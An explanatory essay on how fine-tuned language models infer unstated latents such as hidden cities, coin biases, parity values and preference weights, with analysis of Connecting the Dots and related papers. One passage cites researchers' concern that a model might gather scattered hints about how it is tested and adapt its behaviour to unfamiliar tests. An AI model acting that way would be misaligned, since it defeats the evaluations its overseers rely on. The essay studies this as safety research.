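# How language models infer an unstated objective from scattered fine-tuning examples

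## Hidden values, scattered evidence and what it means to adopt an objective

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text (pretraining) and then often train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually has a narrow purpose, such as getting the model to turn plain-language questions into database queries.

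Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a latent, which is a hidden value that shapes the training examples but is not stated in any of them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a model on distances between a code-named city and other cities, and the model could then name the city as Paris. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe a similar effect from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to take the riskier of two options, with no label on the risky one, could report that they were risk-seeking.

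The identity of a city is a fact, while a taste for risk is closer to an objective, a ranking of outcomes that a series of choices serves. To tell whether the two results are the same achievement, we need to specify what evidence the model had and what it could do afterwards.

### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in the weights

There are two ways to show a model examples. One is in-context learning, which puts them in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with a question. The weights stay the same, and the examples remain available while the model answers. The other is fine-tuning, which uses the examples to change the weights, after which the model answers without the examples in its prompt.

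*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard fine-tuning procedure. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a context and y the desired continuation. Training starts from the pretrained weights Φ₀ and moves in many small steps to new weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ, to raise the probability of each token (word or word fragment) of y given its x. Training maximises a sum over separate pairs, and no term in that sum rewards the model for comparing one example with another. It therefore needs explaining when a model ends up reflecting something that only the whole set reveals.

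In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. In one test, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described that person, and the model had to name the celebrity from the description. It got almost none right after simple fine-tuning, but nearly all of them with the whole dataset in its prompt. Fine-tuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure, but putting them in the prompt still worked better.

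Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with the training documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, on every task where they compared the two methods.

These results conflict less than they seem. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested deduction from facts stated outright in the training text, whereas Treutlein and colleagues tested facts that the text never stated. Treutlein and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison favoured fine-tuning. They chose tasks to demonstrate the fine-tuning effect, did not try to optimise the prompts and did not let the model reason step by step about the examples. The prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two methods.

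The comparison does support a narrower conclusion, that the model probably learned the latent during training rather than inferring it at test time from memorised examples. A model that cannot infer the latent from 200 examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from examples it has to recall. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failure, since going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all.

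### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability they study inductive out-of-context reasoning. Their definition has three ingredients:

- a latent z, drawn from a set Z of possible values;
- a function φ_T that generates training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ from z;
- a function φ_E that generates test questions from the same z.

The model trains on the documents and then answers the questions without them in its prompt, which is why the reasoning is called "out-of-context". It is called "inductive" because the model can infer z only from many documents together. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require having learned z.

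In the city task, z is the identity of "City 50337". A typical training document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, and a typical test question asks which country City 50337 is in. The paper calls questions that ask for z directly "reflection" questions.

The demand for a different form is the most important part of this definition, because without it a model that had merely become good at predicting distances would pass. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues explain why they insisted on it in a post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They worry about a model that picks up scattered hints about how its developers test it and must then work out how to behave in an unfamiliar test, which would take more than practice at the training task.

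A model can also answer correctly because it tends to give that answer anyway. Asked to define an unknown function, it may answer "x + 14" some of the time regardless of its training. For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore compare the probability of the correct answer under the right code name with its average probability under randomly shuffled code names, and count only the excess as learning.

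### Writing an objective as a latent

Nothing in the definition requires z to be a fact about the world. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built training data from hidden preferences. Suppose a buyer compares two condos on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a weight, a number between −100 and +100 that fixes how much the attribute counts and in which direction. If option a has attribute values a₁ to a₅, on a normalised scale, its score is

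ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

and the buyer takes whichever condo scores higher. The training examples show the two options and the choice, never the weights.

This fits the formal set-up exactly. The latent z is the list of five weights. φ_T turns z into choices, as a hidden location is turned into distances, and φ_E turns z into questions about the weights.

Decision theorists have long reasoned both from preferences to choices and from choices to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest rule for getting from preference to choice is to choose, from any menu, an option that is at least as good as every other option on it. In the other direction, if someone chooses X from a menu that includes Y, then X counts as at least as good as Y. Machine learning researchers call this second problem inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse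 reinforcement learning* defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

The backward problem is harder than the city task in one respect, because many objectives can produce the same choices. Doubling all five weights in the condo example changes none of the choices, so even unlimited choices could fix only the proportions between the weights. A city has one location, which enough distances can identify. Naming the wrong city after seeing ample data is therefore a mistake, but a model that arrives at an unintended objective may have found one that fits every training example as well as the intended one.

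### Following, stating and using

There are three things a model may do with a latent after fine-tuning.

The model may *follow* the latent on new items of the kind it trained on. For example, it predicts the distance from City 50337 to a city absent from the training data or, given a pair of condos it has not seen, picks the one that scores higher under the hidden weights.

It may *state* the latent when asked. It answers that City 50337 is Paris, or that ceiling height counts heavily.

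The model may use the latent in a different task. To name a common food in City 50337, for example, it has to combine the city's identity with knowledge from pretraining.

The test questions for inductive out-of-context reasoning measure whether a model can state the objective and use it. Following the objective would not be enough to count as this kind of reasoning, because the items that test for following have the same form as the training data.

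These abilities do not reliably occur together in practice. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum post, one of the researchers notes that the models were much more reliable at predicting the training data than at putting the latent into words. A rough follow-up check there, on models trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden functions, found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model predicted a function's outputs on unfamiliar inputs and how well it wrote out the function's definition. Plunkett and colleagues measured following and stating separately. GPT-4o's choices implied weights that correlated at 0.84 with the hidden ones, while the weights it reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. The second figure compares the model's reports with its own choices, so imperfect learning of the hidden weights does not explain it.

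A model *adopts* an implicit objective when its own choices on new items follow that objective. The term applies only to objectives, so a model that correctly predicts distances from Paris has not adopted anything. Stating an objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. A person can describe a miser's priorities accurately and still give money away, and a model's choices may track an objective's weights even if the model describes those weights badly.

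Plunkett and colleagues attached each set of weights to a named character, so the choices may not be the model's own. The model had to imagine, for example, that it was Macbeth shopping for a condo. If it chose well, it may have learned something about Macbeth, much as it might learn something about City 50337. In the risk experiments, as Wang and colleagues describe them, the model identifies itself as risky or safe. That is a better candidate for adoption in the full sense, although the latent variable is much cruder.

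The Stanford Encyclopedia records a long dispute over whether a pattern of choices is enough for having a preference. Some economists hold that preferences only describe patterns of choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, distinct from the choices people base on them, so a machine can choose as if it had preferences without having any. Both camps can accept adoption as defined above, because it is a claim about the pattern. A similar caution applies to stating. Plunkett and colleagues ask their models to introspect, but take no position on whether introspection explains why the answers are accurate.

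### Complementary and redundant evidence

The city and risk experiments differ in another respect, which is easy to miss because both use large numbers of small examples.

A single distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, gives a second circle, and the two cross in at most two places. A third distance is usually enough to identify the right one. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances, so the circles are really bands and the model needs more of them. This kind of evidence is *complementary*, meaning that each example narrows the possible answers but only the whole set determines the right one.

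When a model is trained on choices between a risky and a safe option, and the right answer is always the risky one, each example illustrates the whole disposition, so the evidence is *redundant*. Repetition still helps, because any one example might also fit another rule, such as "take the larger prize", and further examples can rule out such alternatives. But the model does not have to combine different pieces of information to arrive at "risky".

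Facts do not always come with complementary evidence, nor objectives with redundant evidence. The condo choices are complementary. If the buyer prefers a to b, all one learns is that

ω₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + ω₅(a₅ − b₅) > 0

which eliminates exactly half of the possible settings of the weights. The next choice eliminates part of what remains. No single choice reveals how much the buyer cares about ceilings. So a comparison between the Paris result and the risk result changes two things at once, the kind of latent and the kind of evidence. If models handled one better than the other, the comparison alone could not tell us which difference was responsible.

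A commenter on the Alignment Forum post doubts that complementary evidence shows the model reasons its way to the answer. In his account, the pretrained model can already represent a concept such as "x − 176", and each training step slightly strengthens the link between the code name and whatever concept improves the prediction. After thousands of steps, the model links the code name to the right concept, which it can talk about because of its pretraining. This learning combines evidence only in the sense that many small adjustments add up. The researcher replies that such explanations make sense, but that doing well on the training task does not guarantee that a model can state the latent. The commenter's account would have to explain that gap.

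### LoRA and steering vectors

Testing such accounts means looking at what fine-tuning changes inside the model, and two techniques recur in that work.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues keep each chosen weight matrix W₀ fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that an input x yields W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r can be as low as one or two in a model where d exceeds 12,000.

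A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains one by running the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracting one set of activations from the other and rescaling the difference. Researchers can also train the vector directly. The effects vary considerably across behaviours, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites cases where steering was counterproductive.

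Wang and colleagues connect the two. In the cases they examined, LoRA fine-tuning often amounted to adding a single steering vector, and they conjecture that this vector moves the model towards a concept it already had. Their account is close to the commenter's, and they base it on measurements.

It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. But models that perform equally well can still differ internally, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Treutlein and colleagues ran most of their experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had no access to the algorithm behind it.

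### One feat or two?

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives two examples of inductive out-of-context reasoning. In one, a model infers the behaviour it is learning to display. In the other, it infers a latent value from scattered evidence. Both fit the formal definition, but the definition covers only what goes into training and what the model can do afterwards, so two quite different processes could satisfy it.

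Learning what someone wants from their choices may be the same ability as learning which city a code name refers to, with a ranking of outcomes in place of the city. Or the risk result may not have required the model to combine evidence, and the Macbeth result may be just another fact about a named thing. The most informative comparison would keep the kind of evidence the same and vary only what the model must infer, which would be either a city that no single distance reveals or an objective of its own that no single choice reveals.

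## A hidden city inferred from distances

In the Locations experiment from *Connecting the Dots*, geography determines how much each training example reveals. Treutlein and colleagues picked five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a code with a random five-digit number, such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on questions about where the coded cities lie relative to cities identified by name. Some questions ask for a distance and others for a compass direction. For example, one correct answer is that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

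### The training data

The researchers compared each hidden city, identified by a code, with 500 known ones. They asked for both distance and direction and worded every question in five ways, which gives 5,000 examples per city. Comparing each hidden city with the other four and with itself adds 45 more. The total for all five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples each, is 25,225.

No known city lies within 2,000 km of the hidden one. Otherwise, a single short distance to Versailles would reveal that the hidden city is Paris, and the model would not need to combine several distances. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction to each distance, so that the model could not match it to a figure memorised in pretraining. They converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded all of them to the nearest hundred.

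Every training and test example starts with the same system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. It describes a GPS company that gives cities around the world unique IDs, and it tells the model that it is the company's assistant, with access to a database of the IDs and the real names. The model is therefore given the fact that "City 50337" stands for a real city and only has to work out which one.

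That hint narrows the possible answers considerably, from anything a strange string might mean to places the model already knows, and it makes a city's name the natural answer. But the prompt is identical for all five codes, so it cannot favour Paris over Tokyo for any one of them. Only the distances and directions can distinguish City 50337 from the other four.

### How much one distance reveals

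One training example gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 km. Allowing for the random error, the true figure is somewhere between 11,600 and 12,000 km. (For Paris it is about 11,650 km.) The places at that distance from Santiago form a band around the globe. If the band runs from distance d₁ to distance d₂, and R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, its share of the Earth's surface is

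[cos(d₁/R) − cos(d₂/R)] / 2

with the angles in radians. Here that comes to (−0.247 + 0.308)/2, or about 3%. Rounding to the nearest hundred widens the band to a little under 4%.

So one example eliminates about 96% of the Earth's surface but still leaves some 19 million square kilometres, an area larger than Russia. Paris, London and Brussels are all in it.

Two more distances for the same code, from an illustration in *Connecting the Dots*, quickly shrink the area. City 50337 is 2,300 km from Istanbul, again give or take 200 km. The band around Istanbul crosses the band around Santiago in two places, each covering roughly 200,000 square kilometres. Together they make up less than a tenth of one per cent of the Earth's surface. One is in the eastern Sahara, and the other includes both Paris and Brussels. The third distance, 9,000 km from Seoul, rules out the Sahara and also Brussels, which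 is only about 8,700 km from Seoul. This leaves a small area around the English Channel, with Paris inside it and London almost exactly on its edge.

The compass directions are coarser than the distances, but they also help. The 500 distances for each hidden city are far more than an ideal reasoner would need to identify it.

Training requires the model only to predict distances, not to draw circles on a globe. One simple way to predict hundreds of distances is to treat the code as another name for Paris, since the model has already learned roughly where Paris is during pretraining. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the experiment, describes inductive cases similarly in *Out of context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). He suggests that part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model learns a way to compress the data.

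### What the fine-tuned models could do

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each for one pass through a dataset with its own code names, comparison cities and wordings.

The models did fairly well on the task they had trained for. For known cities that were absent from the training data but, like the cities in it, at least 2,000 km away, their distance predictions were off by 283 km on average. That is well above the average error of 100 km that the researchers had added, so the models had not recovered the true distances as well as the data allowed. They may still have located City 50337 more precisely than to within 283 km, because some of the error may come from a vague idea of where the *other* city is, or from poor arithmetic about distances on a sphere.

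Accuracy dropped for cities closer than 2,000 km and for the hidden city itself, where the right answer is zero. The paper attributes this to the models' difficulty producing distances unlike those in training, which seems plausible because short distances were almost absent from the data. The models therefore applied their knowledge unevenly, whereas a person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris could easily say that it was zero km from Paris.

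The more interesting tests cover information that never appeared in training. When asked which city the code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities. They had to come up with names like "Paris" or "Lagos" without a list of options. The researchers estimated the rate by sampling 100 answers to each question and discarding refusals.

They also asked which of five foods people commonly enjoy in the hidden city. For Paris, one set of options was beef Wellington, Gromperekichelcher, kaassoufflé, boeuf bourguignon and Butterkuchen, so the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. On average, the models assigned 57% probability to the right dish, compared with 20% for random guessing.

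The food question takes two steps. The model has to get from the code to a city or country, which it can only have learned from fine-tuning, and then from the country to a dish, which it can only have learned from pretraining because no fine-tuning example mentions food. It must answer with a single letter, so it can't write down "France" along the way. Evans gives a purer example, in which the model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and must answer immediately. The model has to find the year without writing it down, then use it to find the winner.

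To make the second step easy, the researchers had GPT-4 propose 20 common foods for each country and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could assign to the right country. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to come from failing to locate the city or to connect the two steps than from failing to link a food to France.

A rough calculation suggests that the second step, from city to food, loses little accuracy. A model that identified the city 56% of the time, always got the food right in those cases, and otherwise picked at random from the five options would score about 65%, not far above the actual 57%. The calculation is rough because a model could get the city wrong but the country right, and because choosing from a list is easier than producing a name.

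The two steps are less impressive if fine-tuning simply links the code to the model's existing concept of Paris, as the Alignment Forum commenter's account implies. The food question is then hardly more difficult than asking what people eat in Paris. Even so, in an interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans recalls informally asking various alignment researchers in advance whether models could do this kind of reasoning. For most of the paper's results, they said no.

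The result also depends on the model and the training method. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on these questions. Wang and colleagues, who used the open model Gemma 3 12B with Tokyo as the hidden city, had some success when they trained a single middle layer and almost none when they trained all the layers.

### Ruling out a taste for famous cities

Some of the 56% could come from a habit of naming well-known cities such as Paris.

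Asking GPT-3.5 the same question before fine-tuning gives a weak baseline. The model has never seen the code, so it usually refuses to answer and scores close to zero. Almost any fine-tuned model would look good by comparison.

For open questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore use the shuffled-prompt baseline, which is how often a fine-tuned model names each city regardless of which code the question contains. A model that always answers "Paris" is right about City 50337 and wrong about the other four codes, so it averages 20%. Its shuffled score is also 20%, because it names Paris under every code and the other four cities under none. No model can average more than 20% on this baseline, however it divides its answers among the cities. To reach 56% on the real questions, the models must have given different answers to different codes, and mostly the right ones.

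The untrained model makes a better baseline for multiple-choice questions, because it will pick a letter. If it already picks Paris more often than the other options, the fine-tuned models have a higher score to beat. The researchers put the five options in all 120 possible orders, so that a bias toward the letter A could not raise the score. They also tested three sets of wrong answers: other huge cities, such as Shanghai and Kinshasa; capitals of nearby countries, such as London and Berlin; and other large French cities.

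When the wrong answers are the countries around France, the untrained model tends to choose France because it is in the middle. The researchers avoided this by building the list of options around a different country. For Paris, they used Belgium's neighbours, which include France but do not surround it.

The fine-tuned models consistently beat these baselines, even when the wrong answers were the capitals of nearby countries. This rules out the idea that they simply defaulted to famous cities. A model could still learn roughly where a code belongs and then choose the most famous city in the area. For the codes that stood for Tokyo and Lagos, "somewhere in Japan" and "somewhere near the coast of Nigeria" would be precise enough to produce the right answer. Shuffling the codes would not reveal this, because the model would still answer "Tokyo" only for the code that belonged in Japan.

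### When the hidden city was Ankara

When the true city was Ankara, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby cities within Turkey. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for the main experiment because of such errors. The 56% result therefore comes from favourable cases, and there is no reason to expect the same success with an arbitrary city.

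The models seem to have trouble telling two cities apart when one is much better known than the other, as with Istanbul and Ankara, or Paris and a small city in France. Distance alone doesn't explain the confusion, because Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, almost exactly as far as London is from Paris, and the paper reports that the models can tell London from Paris.

A reasoner's final odds should equal its prior odds, from before it saw the data, multiplied by how many times more likely the data are under one answer than the other. A strong prior preference for Istanbul is reasonable, since people write about Istanbul far more than about Ankara, but no sensible prior could outweigh hundreds of distances. If the hidden city is Ankara and the random error never exceeds 200 km, a single distance to a faraway city rules out Istanbul slightly more than half the time, averaged over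 all directions. The chance that Istanbul is still possible after ten such distances is well under one in a thousand.

So the models were not weighing the evidence in this way, and the way training works suggests why. Training improves predictions in small steps. A model that hasn't linked the code to any location makes errors of thousands of kilometres, and treating the code as Istanbul removes most of that error. Switching from Istanbul to Ankara then corrects only about 220 km on average for faraway cities. If pretraining has made Istanbul easier for training to reach, the model could settle there, because the remaining error would do little to push it towards Ankara.

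This can't be the whole explanation, because the mistake persisted when the data included cities inside Turkey. Over such short distances, confusing Ankara with Istanbul would make many of the predictions badly wrong. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a bias from pretraining stopped the models from learning the right city.

The bias may also act later, when the model answers. Language models are known to drift towards likely text even when a task has one definite answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the right answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) shows that this can happen even after the model has done the work correctly. A model might decode every letter of the non-word STAZ and still answer STAY. Training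 models to reason at length did not remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, whose accuracy on a similar cipher fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

By analogy, a model might have learned Ankara's location and still output "Istanbul" when asked to name the city. Distance predictions that fitted Ankara would mean the model was using the correct latent but misnaming it, whereas predictions that fitted Istanbul would mean it had learned the wrong latent.

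Either fault would matter for a model learning an objective from choices, because some objectives are much more familiar than others. A condo buyer who wants plenty of space is easier to imagine than one who mildly prefers low ceilings, so a model might infer the first buyer's preferences, or describe them, when the data came from the second.

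## Biased coins and Boolean variables: when one example says almost nothing

A single distance to City 50337 rules out most of the world, but a single example in two other *Connecting the Dots* tasks gives much less information. In Coins, each training example depends on one flip of a coin whose bias the model has to learn. In Parity Learning, each example shows only whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd or even. A model could memorise any one of these examples and still know almost nothing about the latent.

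### Four coins and 6,000 flips

The coins have neutral names (KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM) and exist only as objects in an imaginary Python package called "casino_backend". Two of them are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails equally strongly. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5. In half the runs the biased coins landed on their favoured side 80% of the time, and in the other half 70%. They also changed which coin had which bias from run to run, in case the model already had associations with a name such as KLS.

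The simplest training example is a two-line program that imports a coin and prints the result of a flip, which the model has to predict. Other programs use the flip less directly, such as by printing "success" if the coin lands on the side a player bet on. Each of the 15 programs appears 100 times per coin, giving 1,500 rows per coin and 6,000 in all. Only 120 of those rows are distinct, since each program has two possible outputs for each coin. A coin's bias is reflected only in how often each row recurs. With an 80% coin, one output appears four times as often as the other.

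Suppose that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.8, and that both are equally likely at the start. After one head, Bayes' rule gives

P(0.8 | heads) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53

A tail is stronger evidence, since it lowers the probability that the bias is 0.8 to 0.40, but tails are rarer. On average, one flip provides about a hundredth of a bit of information, and it takes a full bit to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

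To work out how many flips are enough, the researchers consider a simple rule that counts the heads in n flips and answers "0.8" if the count reaches a threshold and "0.7" otherwise. With the threshold that makes the fewest errors for each n, the smallest n with an error rate below 10% is 122. A bell-curve approximation explains this number. In 122 flips, a 0.7 coin lands heads 85.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(122 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 5.1. A 0.8 coin averages 97.6 heads, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A threshold near 92 is about 1.28 standard deviations from both averages, and a tenth of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side. Getting the error below 5% takes 200 flips.

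No method that uses independent flips can do better than the best threshold, so a neural network also needs at least 122 flips. The 1,500 rows per coin are about twelve times that minimum.

### What GPT-3.5 could say about the coins

In the most demanding test, models had to judge whether 100 flips of a given coin were more likely to produce 70 heads or 80 (or the same numbers of tails). Every model preferred 80, including those trained on 70% coins, so at face value, half of the models gave the wrong answer.

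But the models trained on 80% coins preferred 80 more strongly. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which data a model had trained on from the probability it gave to 80. Guessing would do that well about once in 56,000 attempts, so the weights clearly held information about the size of the bias, not only its direction.

It is less certain that this took at least 122 rows. Of the 24 models, 22 succeeded (92%), but with so few models the underlying success rate could plausibly be as low as 73%, which an ideal observer could reach with around 30 flips. Even 30 flips would be a good deal of pooling. The more serious reservation is that the researchers had to do the last step themselves by comparing models, because no single model trained on a 70% coin would have shown them the answer.

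Another test asked the model for the coin's probability directly, by having it write the Python code that defines the coin. The researchers counted any value within 0.1 of the truth as correct, so 0.75 would pass for either kind of coin. Scores were still low, though above the baseline. The researchers had tried many other phrasings and kept this one because it seemed to work slightly better.

GPT-3.5 did better when it needed only the direction of the bias. It beat the baseline when asked whether a coin was more or less likely to land heads. It could also use the direction to choose a bet, though nothing in the training data showed how to do so. In one test, the model must bet either 25 or 75 on heads and wins or loses that amount. With an 80% chance of heads, the larger bet gains 45 on average and the smaller one 15. With a 20% chance, those become losses, so the smaller bet is better.

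GPT-3.5 could not tell biased coins from fair ones, though GPT-4 could. When asked whether a coin was fair, the GPT-3.5 models were no more likely to call biased coins biased than to call fair coins biased. This is strange, because they could say which way a coin leaned. Fine-tuning may have left the models expecting some bias in the fair coins too.

### A stronger bias than the data contained

The models' predictions on the training programs surprised the researchers. For outcomes that occurred 80% of the time in the data, the models gave a probability of about 0.97 on average, and every model gave more than 0.9. For outcomes that occurred 70% of the time, the average was 0.82.

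Ordinary training should not end there. Let q be the probability that the model gives to heads. Each head in the data pushes q up with a force proportional to 1 − q, and each tail pushes it down with a force proportional to q. When 80% of the flips are heads, the two balance where

0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.2 × q

which gives q = 0.8. At 0.97, the downward push is about eight times the upward one. The same oddity shows up in the average loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, which for this coin is −[0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)]. It comes to 0.50 at the true value of 0.8 and 0.73 at 0.97. A model that treated the coin as fair would score 0.69, so by the standard of its own training task the exaggerated bias is slightly worse than having learned nothing.

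Treutlein and colleagues say they do not know the reason but offer two possibilities. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chat models to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF can make a model put almost all its probability on one answer, and the same mechanism might explain this result. The other is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something undisclosed that usually helps but backfires on random data.

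*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers some independent support for the first idea. It reports that RLHF and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) both make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, even when accuracy improves. But that describes a chat model before any further fine-tuning, and the models picked up the exaggerated coin bias afterwards.

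Later work suggests that such models can learn realistic probabilities from single random outcomes. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, several of them already trained for chat, to produce random numbers from a specified distribution. One of their two methods used only single draws as the target answers. The models' outputs moved much closer to the right distributions, with error typically falling by a factor of two to four, and the improvement carried over to kinds of distribution not seen in training. However, the prompts named the distribution and its parameters, so the models were learning to act on a stated probability, whereas in Coins the probability is unstated. The result therefore weakens the RLHF explanation but doesn't rule it out. Running Coins on an open model with a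 known training procedure would be a better test.

The exaggeration might also explain some of the weak answers. If a model trained on a 70% coin but learned 0.82, then "80 heads" is an accurate report of what it learned. To check this, the researchers rescored the answers against the learned probabilities. GPT-3.5's written-out probabilities matched these even less closely than they matched the true ones, so its trouble stating the bias did not come only from learning the wrong number.

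Chat models can track a coin's bias more sensibly when the flips are in the prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models' probabilities broadly follow Bayes' rule as flips accumulate in the prompt, and that most deviations come from poor starting assumptions. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the Coins task with the training examples in its prompt, but that task required answering questions about the coins, which is harder than adjusting a prediction for the next flip.

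### Sums that are odd or even

Parity Learning has no randomness, but its evidence is uninformative in another way. The latent is a set of eight Boolean variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0, each with a meaningless five-letter name such as HKDHS. Every training example is a short Python program that adds up four, five or six of these variables and prints the sum's parity (1 if odd, 0 if even). The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each for one pass through 32,000 of these programs.

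Take an equation with three variables:

X1 + X2 + X3 = 1 (mod 2)

Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the equation: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Eliminating the other half provides one bit of information, about a hundred times what one coin flip provides. But X1 is 1 in two of the remaining assignments and 0 in the other two, as are X2 and X3, so each variable is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

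Now add two more equations, neither of which reveals any variable by itself:

X1 + X2 = 1 (mod 2)

X2 + X3 = 0 (mod 2)

Adding the first two equations gives two X1s, two X2s and one X3 on the left, and 2 on the right. The doubled terms and the 2 are even, so X3 must be even too, which means X3 = 0. The third equation then gives X2 = 0, and the second gives X1 = 1. In their post about *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers describe the task as finding values that satisfy logical constraints, and suggest that many real reasoning problems could have this form.

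Solving for eight variables takes at least eight equations, and at least one must be a sum of five terms. Flipping every 0 and 1 changes an even number of terms in a sum of four or six and leaves the answer the same, so those sums can't distinguish the true values from the flipped ones.

A computer can solve these systems quickly by combining equations, as above. Fine-tuning treats each example separately, so it has no step that combines equations. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that this restriction makes parity hard to learn by gradient descent, the small-step procedure behind fine-tuning, as the number of variables grows. GPT-3.5's task has only eight variables, which allow 256 settings, so the proof does not show that the task is infeasible.

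Learning from examples in the prompt doesn't seem to be easier. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) reports that transformers, the type of network used in language models, failed to learn parities from examples in their input. Simple networks trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples were almost perfect. Similarly, GPT-3.5 could not predict the output of another program even with 200 of the training programs in its prompt.

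### What GPT-3.5 knew about the variables

When asked for the value of a single variable, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, in both Python and plain English. The open model Llama 3 also beat the baseline on this task.

Guessing would score 50%, so a model could score about 80% by knowing only five of the eight values and guessing the other three. A score of 80% is also too low to explain good performance on the sums. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each value right, it would get the sum of five different variables right only 54% of the time. A model that predicts such sums reliably must therefore know the values better than its 80% score indicates, or be getting the sums in some other way.

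The model could have done well by memorising groups of names. Ignoring order, there are only 2,838 different groups of four, five or six names, and 32,000 training examples cover most of them several times. The test programs of the same kind were new, but many would have contained a familiar group in a different order or with different surrounding code. Success on them therefore doesn't show that the model had learned any individual variable.

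The downstream tests are better evidence for that. In these, the model had to divide a variable by three, insert it into a piece of text, print one of two words depending on its value, or say whether two variables were equal. In a reversed test, it had to pick a variable with a given value from a list of names. Overall, the models beat the baseline on these tests, but they often gave invalid answers, which the researchers attributed to training in which the only possible answers were 0 and 1. For four of the tests, the prompt therefore included worked examples of the new task. These examples used other variables, so they didn't reveal any of the hidden values.

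### Counting and combining

The two tasks require combining examples in different ways. Coin flips are interchangeable, so only the number of heads matters. Fine-tuning suits this well because its many small updates add up to a record of how often heads came up. The same process could learn the preference of someone who usually, but not always, picks the option they like better.

Adding up small updates from individual examples may not be enough to learn parity, because what one equation implies about a variable depends on the other equations. Training might get around this gradually. Once the weights favour the right values for X2 and X3, an equation that contains X1, X2 and X3 starts to push X1 towards its right value too, but something would first have to make the weights favour those values.

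The design of the task may provide it. Because a program can draw the same name more than once, some sums cancel down to a single variable. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. This happens in about 18% of five-term sums, or roughly 6% of all training programs if the three lengths are equally common. That is about 1,900 examples, around 240 per variable, from which a model could learn a variable's value if it can spot the cancellation. Parity Learning is therefore weaker evidence for combining separate clues than the algebra suggests, and a version with no repeated names would be more convincing.

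No one has directly studied the mechanism in these tasks, either. Wang and colleagues tested their steering-vector explanation on hidden cities and hidden functions, but not on coins or parity.

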